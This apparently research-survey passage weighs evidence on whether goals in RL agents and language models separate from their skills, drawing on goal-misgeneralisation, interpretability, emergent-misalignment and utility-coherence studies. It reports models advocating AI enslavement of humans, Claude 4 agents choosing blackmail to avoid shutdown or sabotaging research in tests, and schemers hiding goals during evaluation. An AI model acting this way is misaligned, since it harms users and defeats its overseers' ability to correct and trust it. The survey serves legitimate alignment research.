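Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in some levels. Randomising its position in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the agents far more likely to go for the coin, and more randomisation helped further. Davis cited this result against the counting argument. It shows that a few levels in which the two goals lead to different places can be enough for reward to favour the intended goal. Because the researchers trained separate agents and did not change the goal of one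 that already had the skills, the result doesn't show that an agent's goal can be swapped for another.

An agent can keep its skills while pursuing the wrong goal without storing the two separately. A single habit, "keep moving right and jump over whatever is in the way", would produce the same behaviour. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that a CoinRun agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. If so, "it wants to reach the right-hand side" may be a fair summary of what the agent does without corresponding to any part of the network, as goal reductionists would expect.

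The algorithm in these experiments trains an actor, which chooses actions, alongside a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimate was high at the end of the level whether or not a coin was there, and highest just before the wall. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the actor ran straight through it in all 114 trials, leaving the point of highest estimated reward. Someone who treated the critic's estimates as the agent's goal would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

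### The maze network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), a study Alex Turner supervised, examines the inside of a similar agent. The agent is a network with 3.5 million parameters that Langosco's group had trained to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

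The choice is partly predictable. The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner divide at some square. They fitted a statistical model to predict the network's choice from three distances: from the cheese to the corner, from the dividing square to the cheese in a straight line, and from that square to the cheese along the path. The model was right in 82.4 per cent of mazes, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing "cheese". Straight-line distance mattered even after they allowed for path length. A planner that minimised only path length would ignore straight-line distance, since the agent can't walk through walls. The result fits shard theory well, because an influence that becomes stronger when cheese is nearby would produce this pattern.

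To find where the network represents the cheese, the researchers examined a layer about halfway through it. This layer has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. In 11 of them, the activations were high where the cheese was. The researchers replaced these channels' activations with ones recorded in a different maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the two mazes, the network's most likely move at the dividing square changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place in both, the move changed in 11 per cent. The 11 channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, though not entirely, through the cheese's location.

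The researchers could also redirect the agent by setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value. This often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze, even when there was cheese somewhere else. It didn't work for every location, and it worked less well far from the route to the top-right corner. On a scale where 1 means that the agent always takes the direct route to the chosen square, editing one channel scored 0.647 on average in small mazes, and editing all 11 scored 0.695. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either, so the network must have other cheese-seeking circuits that the researchers hadn't found.

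Both sides can cite this result as evidence. Editing one number redirected the network's existing navigation skills without retraining, which is roughly what a goal slot would allow. But the influence of cheese was spread over at least 11 channels and probably other circuits, and it competed with a separate pull towards the corner.

Another problem is that these channels may only record where the cheese is, rather than represent a goal. A commuter who is told that the office has moved, and believes it, will drive to the new address but still wants to get to work. Similarly, the edit may have changed the network's information about where the cheese is without changing its goal.

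Another experiment supports this reading. The researchers calculated a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in a maze. Subtracting it made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, often as if the maze contained none. Adding it had no effect on cheese-seeking. If the vector had controlled how strongly cheese attracted the agent, adding it should have had some effect, unless the attraction was already at its maximum.

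The researchers made a similar vector for the top-right corner. Adding it drew the agent towards the corner, and they could subtract the cheese vector at the same time without either edit interfering with the other. This favours the view that the network has several contextual influences rather than a single goal. It is weaker evidence that goals and skills are entangled, since the edits may not have changed a goal.

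### Choosing between keys

*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes a later experiment with a network trained on a game called Heist. The agent has to collect blue, green and red keys, in that order, and open the matching locks before it can reach a gem. When the researchers removed the locks and put each object in its own arm of a cross-shaped maze, the agent still took the blue key 93 per cent of the time.

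They then added the same number to every activation in one layer. When they added 4.8, the agent took the green key 94 per cent of the time and navigated as competently as before. When they subtracted 5.8, it took the red key 52 per cent of the time. The network used the same channels for all the keys, at different levels of activation.

This is closer to a slot than anything in the maze network, since one number selects the target and the agent uses the same navigation skills for every target. But training had already rewarded the agent for a sequence that included all of these targets. Strongly negative activations mark the places it still has to visit and fade as it collects each key, so adding a positive number makes the network's state resemble a later stage of the game. The edit seems to move the agent along a list it has already learned, and it doesn't show that anyone could add a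 new item to that list.

The summary also warns that large edits push activations outside their normal range, where the network might respond through a mechanism it doesn't ordinarily use. Most of the results come from one saved copy of one small network.

### Learned plans in Sokoban

An agent that plans is a better place to look for a separate goal, because it needs some way to choose between plans. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible to complete. Three studies examined a type of network that has a memory but no built-in search procedure, trained on Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning.

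Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether this network had nevertheless learned to plan. They used probes, simple classifiers trained to detect a particular fact from a network's activations. For each square of the board, the probes predicted which way the agent would next enter that square and which way it would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and they became more accurate when the researchers gave the network extra time before its first move.

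Editing the activations changed the agent's behaviour. The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, and used the probes' patterns to push the network towards the long route. Depending on the layer they edited, the agent took the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of levels, compared with about 30 per cent with random patterns. Edits to a box's route succeeded in 56 to 81 per cent of levels. This is good evidence that the network has plans and acts on them. However, the main probes detected planned moves, not their purpose.

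Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, came closer to testing for a goal. They trained probes to predict which box the agent would push next and which target it would fill next, as well as its directions of movement. They then edited the activations to change each probe's output and counted how often the agent's behaviour changed to match. The table reports the probes' accuracy as an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both false alarms and missed cases.

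| What the probe predicts | Accuracy (F1) | Edits that changed behaviour to match |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in which boxes will move | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The network's plan for the boxes is easy to read and change, but its next target is hard to read or change. The researchers also looked for a value the network assigns to each plan and didn't find one. A failed probe is weak evidence that something is absent, because the network may represent it in a form that a simple probe can't read.

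When the researchers stopped pushing the network towards a worse plan, it usually formed a better one and followed it. Its tendency to solve the puzzle therefore doesn't depend on its current plan. To find the source of that tendency, researchers have to look at the parameters that build the plans.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) found that 59 of the network's 96 channels store parts of a route, such as "a box on this square will move right". Wiping the memory of these channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, while wiping the other 37 reduced it by 10.5 per cent. Small filters start a piece of route next to each box and target, and other filters extend the pieces square by square until they meet. A wall produces negative values that spread back along a route and erase it. Where two routes conflict, the one with stronger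 activations suppresses the other.

This account lets researchers ask where in the network the goal is. Eight channels, separate from the route channels, mostly mark the positions of targets, the agent and boxes. Like the cheese channels, they hold information about location. The network takes boxes to targets because its filters start routes at targets. If researchers could edit those filters to respond to another kind of square, and the rest of the planner then pushed boxes there just as reliably, this part of the goal would be nearly exchangeable.

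The network's preference for short routes, by contrast, is entangled with its planning in the strict sense, because the same parameters carry out the planning and determine what the network prefers. The training reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, so a planner with a separate objective might record and compare the routes' lengths. The route channels contain no such record. The network usually chooses shorter routes because the filters extend every route at the same pace, so the two ends of a short one meet sooner. The researchers used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

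Taufeeque and colleagues regard the network as the first clear example of a mesa-optimiser agent, with a learned value function in its route channels. That would show that ordinary reinforcement can produce planning, and it gives some support to both the simplicity argument and the view that capable agents become coherent. But the 2019 definition of a mesa-optimiser requires a search for options that score well on an explicitly represented objective. In this network, the same activation represents both a possible push and how strongly the network favours it. This resembles the "bidding" of shards more than a planner with a separately stored goal.

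Skill was easier to change separately from the goal. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but when the researchers multiplied the strength of the route-extending filters by 1.4, it solved a 40-by-40 level. It was still pushing boxes onto targets, so the goal had not changed. The simplicity argument requires the reverse, a change of goal that leaves the abilities intact.

The game may explain part of the result. Every level has the same goal, so training did not favor a network whose goal could be swapped for another, and Millidge's argument predicts that such a network would not develop.

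### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Language models provide a different kind of evidence. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes an effect that the team first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on a smaller set of examples, in this case 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security flaws. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. It said that AIs should enslave humans, and suggested a contract killing to a user who complained about their husband.

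On a selected set of such questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, and the original never did. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50 per cent. The researchers call the effect emergent misalignment. It didn't appear when they trained on secure code, or when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching. The model therefore seems to have learned from the apparent intention behind the code as well as from the code itself.

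Shard theory predicts some of this, since an influence should be strongest in situations like those where training strengthened it. Misaligned answers were more common when a question asked for a reply in the form of Python code, and in another experiment the model misbehaved only when the user's message contained a particular trigger. But a theory of narrow, local habits would not have predicted that training a model to write bad code would change its advice about marriage. A supporter of shard theory would have to say that fine-tuning strengthened a broad influence that already existed.

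*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* examines why training produces general misalignment instead of bad behaviour limited to one subject. A model can learn to give bad answers on one subject and stay well behaved elsewhere, but the researchers got this result only by adding a penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour. Without the penalty, training produced general misalignment, which fitted the data more efficiently and was more stable. The simplicity argument relies on this sort of inductive bias.

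Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues offer another explanation in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*. Networks represent different features with overlapping patterns, so strengthening the feature that a task requires also strengthens harmful features with similar patterns. On this account, that is why misbehaviour spreads. The two explanations are compatible, since overlap might make the general solution easy to reach.

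### Persona directions

Several groups have traced emergent misalignment to a few directions, which are fixed patterns of activation in a network. Researchers can add a direction to the network's activations or remove it, and they call this steering.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and each of these data sets made it broadly misaligned (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). To see what had changed inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many components, only a few of which are active at once. Out of 2.1 million components, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had increased most, steered the model with each, and narrowed the list to the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

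The most effective feature corresponds to what the researchers call a "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. The researchers limited the steering strength so that no more than 10 per cent of answers became incoherent. Ordinary training could also reverse the misalignment, and about 200 harmless examples were enough for the model that had learned to write insecure code.

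Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, found a similar control in a smaller open model. They subtracted the model's average activations over aligned answers from its average over misaligned ones to get a direction. Adding this direction to the original chat model misaligned it. Removing it restored good behaviour in the fine-tuned model, and also in models fine-tuned on other data. They also caused the misalignment by training an add-on so small that it amounts to one fixed direction multiplied by one number.

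These controls resemble a goal slot. They are tiny compared with the network, they work in both directions, and a control taken from one model works in others. They also seem not to affect skills. *Geometric structure of emergent misalignment* describes a method by Casademunt and colleagues that removes misalignment directions during fine-tuning. It reduced emergent misalignment tenfold, and the models still learned the task. If a model's character can change this much while its abilities stay the same, then at least one thing people might call its values is largely separable from those abilities.

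How easily training reaches the control is also relevant to description length. In reinforcement learning, the model receives only a score for each answer, which carries far less information than a written example. Wang and colleagues found that rewarding wrong answers still caused broad misalignment. They suggest that misalignment is "easy to specify" because the model may already have a representation of it. Carlsmith's pointer to an existing concept would need only a short description for the same reason.

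Two directions can both cause misbehaviour even though they are almost unrelated where they enter the network, which does not fit neatly with the idea of a single slot. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* compares the direction in the small add-on with the main misalignment direction and reports a cosine similarity of only 0.04, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they have nothing in common. Their effects become similar later in the network.

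### Why a persona need not be a goal

A direction can change many behaviours without representing anything that the model is trying to achieve. Similarly, a person's blood alcohol level is a single number, and raising it makes them ruder, more reckless at the wheel and worse at keeping secrets, but it is not a goal. A goal, in the sense that matters for scheming, favours particular results, and the actions it leads to depend on what would bring those results about in the circumstances.

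Emergently misaligned models don't generally behave like schemers working towards a hidden goal. Betley and colleagues describe the harm as "diffuse" and "non-goal-directed". A model that tells one user to rob a bank and another to take out-of-date medicine isn't obviously working towards anything. It also misbehaves openly during tests, which a schemer would avoid.

Personas and goals are not sharply separate, because a persona could bring goals with it. A model that continues a story in the voice of a villain has to represent what the villain wants. After training on bad advice, some of OpenAI's reasoning models described themselves in their written reasoning as having a "bad boy" persona. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) summarises one account, in which a model learns to imitate many characters from its training text, and later training selects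 and refines one of them. The paper notes that this account doesn't predict how coherent the selected character will be, or whether the character explains everything the model does.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, August 2026) supports the idea that the characters come from text. The researchers studied four open models and found that steering a single feature could make aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, or bring misaligned models nearly back to normal. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

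However, fine-tuning on those documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, while fine-tuning on questions and answers that the researchers generated from the same content did. Training a model to answer like a villain apparently matters more than training it on text about villains. This fits shard theory's emphasis on which outputs training strengthens, though the theory would have to include influences that a model acquires by predicting text.

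The persona results therefore support only part of the simplicity argument. They show that a small change made in training can greatly alter a network's behavior, and that training sometimes produces the general change rather than the narrow one. But the change selects a character that was common in the training text. Nothing in these experiments suggests that a goal about gold coins would be equally easy to install, or that a model with that goal would behave well in order to get more coins.

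### Testing whether a goal is separable

A decisive test would change an agent's goal and measure how much of its skill carries over. Taufeeque and colleagues define a plan as causally represented when a simple probe can read it from the network's activations and editing those activations changes the agent's later actions as the probe predicts. The same two conditions could apply to a goal, which makes them a useful starting point for this test.

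*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) limits its decoder's ability to work out a plan for itself. The decoder predicts every step of a language model's route at once, so it can't guess later moves by continuing from earlier ones. A probe for goals would need a similar restriction, because a powerful one could infer the agent's goal from the layout of the maze.

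The edit then has to produce competent pursuit of the new goal. Let $P_0$ be how often the agent achieves the new goal before the edit, $P_1$ how often it does so afterwards, and $P^*$ how often a similar agent would achieve it if it had trained for that goal all along. The share of skill that carries over is

$$T = \frac{P_1 - P_0}{P^* - P_0}$$

A perfect slot would give $T = 1$, and a system like the commuter who memorised one route would give a value near 0. If we assume that an agent trained to take a particular key would always take it, the edit that made the Heist agent choose the green key gives a $T$ of about 0.94, and the edit for the red key gives about 0.5.

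The new goal should be something the agent can recognise but has never earned a reward for. High values for familiar targets wouldn't settle the question, because the Heist agent had practised with every key. Researchers would also have to check that they had changed the goal and not a belief. In the maze, they would leave the cheese channels correct and make the agent seek another object whose position it also represents correctly.

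Researchers should try the same edit in situations that require different skills. If an agent stores one goal in one place, an edit there that changes how it navigates should also change what it does when it fights an enemy or opens a lock. If it has many contextual influences, the edit will change its behavior in some of these situations but not others.

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) examined models that control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. In one layer, 20 of 1,024 dimensions were enough to tell four tasks apart with 71.9 per cent accuracy, and these overlapped very little with the dimensions that most affected movement. When the researchers replaced about 2 per cent of the activations with values from another task, the robot's movements remained intact. But they didn't show that it switched to the other task, so they didn't establish that those activations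 control its goal. Some separation between goal and skill is unsurprising in these models, because they receive a new instruction for each task. The models would be more useful for checking a test of separability, which ought to give a high score to a system that takes its goal as an input.

The test also has to measure the size of the change if it is to bear on the simplicity argument. After swapping the goal, researchers could let gradient descent repair whatever no longer worked, then estimate how many bits it takes to describe all the changes. Even if the edit looked clean, the repairs could cancel a schemer's advantage if they took more bits than the schemer's simpler goal saved.

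The answer may also depend on how many goals an agent has had to pursue, as the comparison between a map and separate lists of turns suggests. Researchers could train otherwise identical agents on one goal, five goals and fifty goals, and measure $T$ for each. If $T$ rose steadily with the number of goals, the results from CoinRun, the maze and Sokoban would be a poor guide to general-purpose systems. The assumption behind the simplicity argument would also become more plausible as developers trained their models on more kinds of task.

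## Whether models' preferences are consistent across contexts

If capable agents become coherent, as Yudkowsky expects, a single utility function should fit the choices of more capable models better than those of less capable ones. Researchers can test this without looking inside a network, by offering a model many choices and checking whether its answers are consistent. Shard theory suggests that a model's answers will depend on the context, at least until the model has reflected on its values. The simplicity argument implies that a schemer has the same goal in every context, but it predicts less about these tests because a schemer would hide that goal from anyone who asked about it.

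### From choices to a utility function

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested more than 20 chat models in this way. They used 500 short descriptions of events, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed a model two of these at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer (a forced choice). They usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options, so that they could estimate the probability of the model choosing one event over the other. Five hundred events make 124,750 pairs, so they asked about a sample and concentrated on pairs that seemed close in value.

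The simplest check on the answers is to look for cycles. Suppose a model prefers a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot, and a parrot to a kayak. As with Yudkowsky's pizza toppings, no utility function can represent these preferences. Two of the eight ways to answer the three questions are cycles, one in each direction, so a model that answered at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time.

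A more demanding check is to fit a utility function to some of a model's choices and see how well it predicts the others. Because the answers vary, Mazeika and colleagues gave each event $x$ an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$. To predict a choice between $x$ and $y$, they divided the difference in average utility by a measure of the combined spread:

$$d = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}$$

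The probability that the model chooses $x$ should equal the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below $d$. For example, if the kayak has an average utility of 1, the horse has an average utility of 0, and each utility has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the kayak about 84 per cent of the time.

A model can have contextual values even if its preferences within each context contain no cycles and fit a utility function perfectly. For example, it might rank a kayak above a horse and a horse above a parrot when planning a holiday, but reverse the order when writing a children's story. To detect this, researchers have to work out the model's utilities separately in each context and compare them.

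### What changes with scale

Mazeika and colleagues tested models ranging from one with half a billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, were more coherent on most measures. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples contained a cycle. The fitted utility functions predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones.

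Larger models also came closer to maximising expected utility. The researchers offered them gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared the utility of each gamble with the average utility of its prizes. The gap shrank as models became more capable, even when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves, such as each candidate's chance of winning an election.

In another test, the researchers described 20 situations in which one state leads to another with some probability, such as hard work leading to a promotion. Larger models valued the earlier state roughly in proportion to how much they valued its likely results. This pattern mostly disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely. The models seem to have valued some states as a means to others, based on what they had learned about the world.

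These results are the best evidence so far for the coherence view, but they may have a different cause from the one Yudkowsky describes. He argues that an inconsistent agent loses things it wants. A chat model that prefers a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot and a parrot to a kayak loses nothing, because nobody makes it trade. Mazeika and colleagues also found that the utilities of larger models resemble one another, even when different companies built them, and they suspect the cause is overlapping training text. A model that has learned more of what people write about good and bad events could give more consistent answers without any pressure to avoid losses.

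Forced choices also reveal little about the preferential gaps that Thornley describes, because a model will choose each of two events about half the time whether it is indifferent between them or has a preferential gap. Thornley's test of adding a dollar to one option would distinguish the two cases. The larger models were more decisive, so they had fewer undecided pairs of either kind.

### When the wording changes the answer

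Mazeika and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini kept the same utilities when the question changed. They translated the question into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased it, relabelled the options, and placed it after long records of software work. In every case, the utilities from the different versions of the question were highly correlated.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found much less stability in five leading models, including GPT-4o. They gave the models 180 questions from international opinion surveys and changed only the format, either by reversing the order of the answers or by asking for the number of an answer instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average answer often moved by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the people of different countries.

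They also tested preferences indirectly, through a hiring task. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters into pairs with similar content but contrasting values, such as individualism and collectivism, and the models judged which letter was better. Asking the models for reasons before the rating strongly affected their preferences between long-term and short-term outlooks (effect size 0.77) but barely affected their attitudes to hierarchy (0.015). Some preferences also changed when the model played a career coach or a job applicant instead of a hiring manager.

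The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because a correlation across 500 events depends mostly on the large differences in utility between them. Suppose four events have utilities of −3, 0, 0.1 and 3 under one wording, and −3, 0.1, 0 and 3 under another. The correlation is above 0.999, but the model's preference between the middle two has reversed. A model will rank an asteroid strike below a kayak however the question is asked, but two cover letters with the same content may be so close in utility that a small change in the question decides between them. An agent with a stable but noisy utility function would show the same pattern, so shifts between close options are only weak evidence for contextual values.

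Some format effects may also come from indifference. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever option that was, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. In support, they found that utility functions predicted choices better when they averaged the answers over both orders of the options. But averaging can also hide real dependence on context. If a model chose the kayak 90 per cent of the time in one setting and 10 per cent in another, an analyst who pooled the two would conclude that it was indifferent.

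The effect of asking for reasons is harder to explain as a habit of picking one letter. Shard theory can explain it, since reasoning raises new considerations that could activate different influences. But a coherent agent can also change its answer after reasoning, because it may notice something relevant. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to test whether the answers keep changing with further reasoning or settle.

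### How many lives for one

The most widely applicable critique of *Utility Engineering* is that it forces models to choose. Khan and colleagues tested this critique on the paper's most striking result. Mazeika and colleagues had asked GPT-4o to choose between different numbers of lives in different countries, and calculated that it would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues asked the same model to compare 11 of these countries in pairs. GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no midpoint, but it chose "No preference" every time when they added a neutral midpoint.

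A habit for breaking ties could explain why a model that values all lives equally names one country more often than another. It doesn't directly explain an exchange rate of ten to one, because ten lives against one is not a tie. But the exchange rate comes from a curve that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to the utilities of $N$ lives in country $X$:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

Suppose two countries have the same value of $a$, and their values of $b$ differ by 0.23. The exchange rate between them is $e^{0.23/a}$. If $a$ is 1, the rate is about 1.26 lives to one. If the model's choices depend little on how many lives are at stake, so that $a$ is only 0.1, the same difference in $b$ produces a rate of about ten to one. A large exchange rate can therefore reflect either a strong bias between countries or a weak bias combined with low sensitivity to the number of lives.

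The neutral answers don't prove that GPT-4o values lives equally either. Mazeika and colleagues point out that a model may deny such a preference when asked outright, and a "No preference" option makes that denial easy. A better test would keep the neutral option but compare unequal numbers of lives, such as one Japanese life and five American ones. A model that valued lives equally should choose the five.

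Supporters of shard theory could accept both results. On their view, one influence is active when the question invites a statement about equality, another is active when the model must pick a side, and neither format measures the "real" exchange rate. Someone who thinks the model has a single utility function must explain which format measures it and why the other does not.

### From answers to actions

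A person might rank health above sweets in every survey and still eat sweets every evening, so consistent answers don't guarantee consistent actions. A chess program works consistently towards winning but can't state a preference. The arguments about scheming and money pumps both concern what an agent does.

Mazeika and colleagues came slightly closer to testing action by asking open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at a particular museum. They compared the answers with utilities they had calculated from forced choices. The largest models' answers matched the highest-utility option a little over 60 per cent of the time. This shows that the utilities are more than a product of the "A" or "B" format, though the answers often didn't match and still only described hypothetical actions.

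Models' stated preferences, at least, seem fairly easy to replace. The researchers also fine-tuned a small version of Meta's Llama to match the choices of a simulated assembly of American citizens, which raised its agreement with the assembly on new questions from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. The model chose its highest-utility option in 36.6 per cent of open questions before this training and 30 per cent afterwards, so its free answers matched its new preferences almost as often as they had matched the old ones.

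A direct test of coherent action would measure the same trade-off in several kinds of work. For example, researchers could measure how much of a task a model will leave unfinished to avoid misleading someone, both when writing code and when negotiating a price. An agent with one utility function should give up about the same amount in both if the stakes are the same. If the amounts differed greatly, someone could in principle arrange tasks so that the model misled people more and finished less, much as Alice lost fruit by trading at inconsistent rates.

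### Errors that vary between attempts

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied consistency by giving models the same task many times. They wanted to know whether AI systems fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by doing things that serve no goal. To measure this, they split a model's error into two parts. Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one, and variance is the spread of its results around their own average:

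$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. The target answer for each of the invented models below is 10.

| Answers over many attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 12 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 and 13, equally often | 4 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 8 and 12, equally often | 0 | 4 | 1 |

For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used a version of this formula that works with probabilities. For programming tasks, they recorded which automatic tests each attempt passed. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, usually with at least 30 attempts per model at each question.

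Errors were more incoherent on questions that led a model to reason for longer or take more actions. Such questions are generally harder, so the researchers also compared longer-than-median attempts with shorter attempts at the same question. Errors in the longer attempts were clearly more incoherent, even though accuracy was about the same. But when the researchers told models to reason for longer, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Longer reasoning therefore doesn't always cause incoherence. An attempt may be unusually long because the model has lost track of the problem.

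Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent than smaller models' errors on easy questions, but as incoherent or more so on the hardest questions, although this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate, step by step, a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As they made the networks larger, bias fell much faster than variance.

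They conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the pursuit of a stable goal. If so, the coherence view predicts the wrong trend. However, the amount of variance in a system's errors doesn't establish whether it has a goal. A chess player who always tries to win may blunder differently in every game, and a model that has learned a false fact will repeat it consistently without wanting anything. In the experiment with the mathematical surface, the larger networks understood the target better but were still unreliable at reaching it. They were more incoherent by this measure, but someone interested in goals would say that their goal had become clearer.

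Error-incoherence is also a ratio, so it can rise while a model becomes more consistent. If a larger model reduces squared bias from 4 to 1 and variance from 4 to 2, its total error falls from 8 to 3, but its error-incoherence rises from 50 to 67 per cent. The finding is therefore compatible with that of Mazeika and colleagues, because larger models' choices could become steadier overall while a larger share of their remaining error was random.

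A schemer would be hard to detect in this way because, while waiting for an opportunity, it would attempt the tasks sincerely and make the same scattered mistakes as an honest model. Hägele and colleagues also limit their conclusion to tasks on which training rewards what developers want. They split bias into a part that comes from the model missing its training objective and a part that comes from the objective being wrong. They worry that the second part would dominate as models improve, because greater capability reduces the other sources of error but not this one.

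One argument for expecting incoherence is that random deviations build up over a long series of actions unless something corrects them. Averaging several attempts removes much of the variance in a quiz, but an agent usually can't undo its actions in the world. Another is that, of all the ways a system could change over time, only a vanishingly small fraction amount to optimising a fixed objective. This counting argument has the same weakness as the one for scheming, which is that training can produce rare kinds of network. For example, it produces networks that can add, although only a tiny fraction of possible networks can.

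Contextual values could produce varied errors too. If several influences are almost equally strong, a random difference early in an attempt could determine which one prevails. But ordinary unreliability would produce the same pattern, so these measurements don't favour shard theory over the view that a model pursues a single goal imperfectly.

### Training that carries over and training that doesn't

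A better way to distinguish the positions is to train a value in one setting and look for it in another. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic did this with Claude models. They tested the models in fictional situations where, working as agents, they could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotage research, or frame someone for a crime.

Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail in tests. Nearly all of their safety training consisted of ordinary conversations without tools, and Kutasov and colleagues now think that the good behaviour it produced did not extend to work as an agent. Shard theory predicts this kind of failure. The researchers also suggest that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what its training text implies an AI in a dramatic story would do. In support of this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in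 the test had a name other than Claude.

The team then tried several kinds of extra training. The rates below are averages over the three kinds of misconduct.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusing to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning in the answers | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
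| A larger set of such dilemmas | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advising users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on dilemmas like those in the test could nearly eliminate misconduct on the test, but it did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. The model that had learned to give advice did best on those audits. Anthropic saw a similar pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had also trained on such dilemmas. It almost never chose blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

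The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The team had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why, and without this step the rate of misconduct rose to 19 per cent. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also helped. In one experiment, it reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. These improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning.

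The failure of the narrow training fits shard theory well, but the success of the advice training is harder for it to explain. A model trained only on advising other people behaved better when it had to act for itself, with tools, in a different kind of situation. A supporter could say that the training strengthened a broad influence that is active whenever the model thinks about ethics. That is reasonable, but it resembles the explanation needed for emergent misalignment. Since shard theory can explain both narrow and broad effects afterwards, its supporters need to predict beforehand which one will occur.

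The other two positions also get some support. Learning reasons instead of cases is close to what Ngo calls value systematization, in which a simple principle replaces many separate values, so the advice results fit the coherence view. The simplicity argument is right that training sometimes produces a general change where a narrow one would have been enough. But here, training on tens of millions of tokens of dilemmas produced the narrow change, so a bias towards general solutions can't be the full explanation.

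Narrow learning explains the models' behaviour more simply than a hidden goal does. A schemer that recognised tests could also do well on the familiar ones and badly elsewhere, but a competent schemer would have avoided misbehaving in the audits, and the models misbehaved there too.

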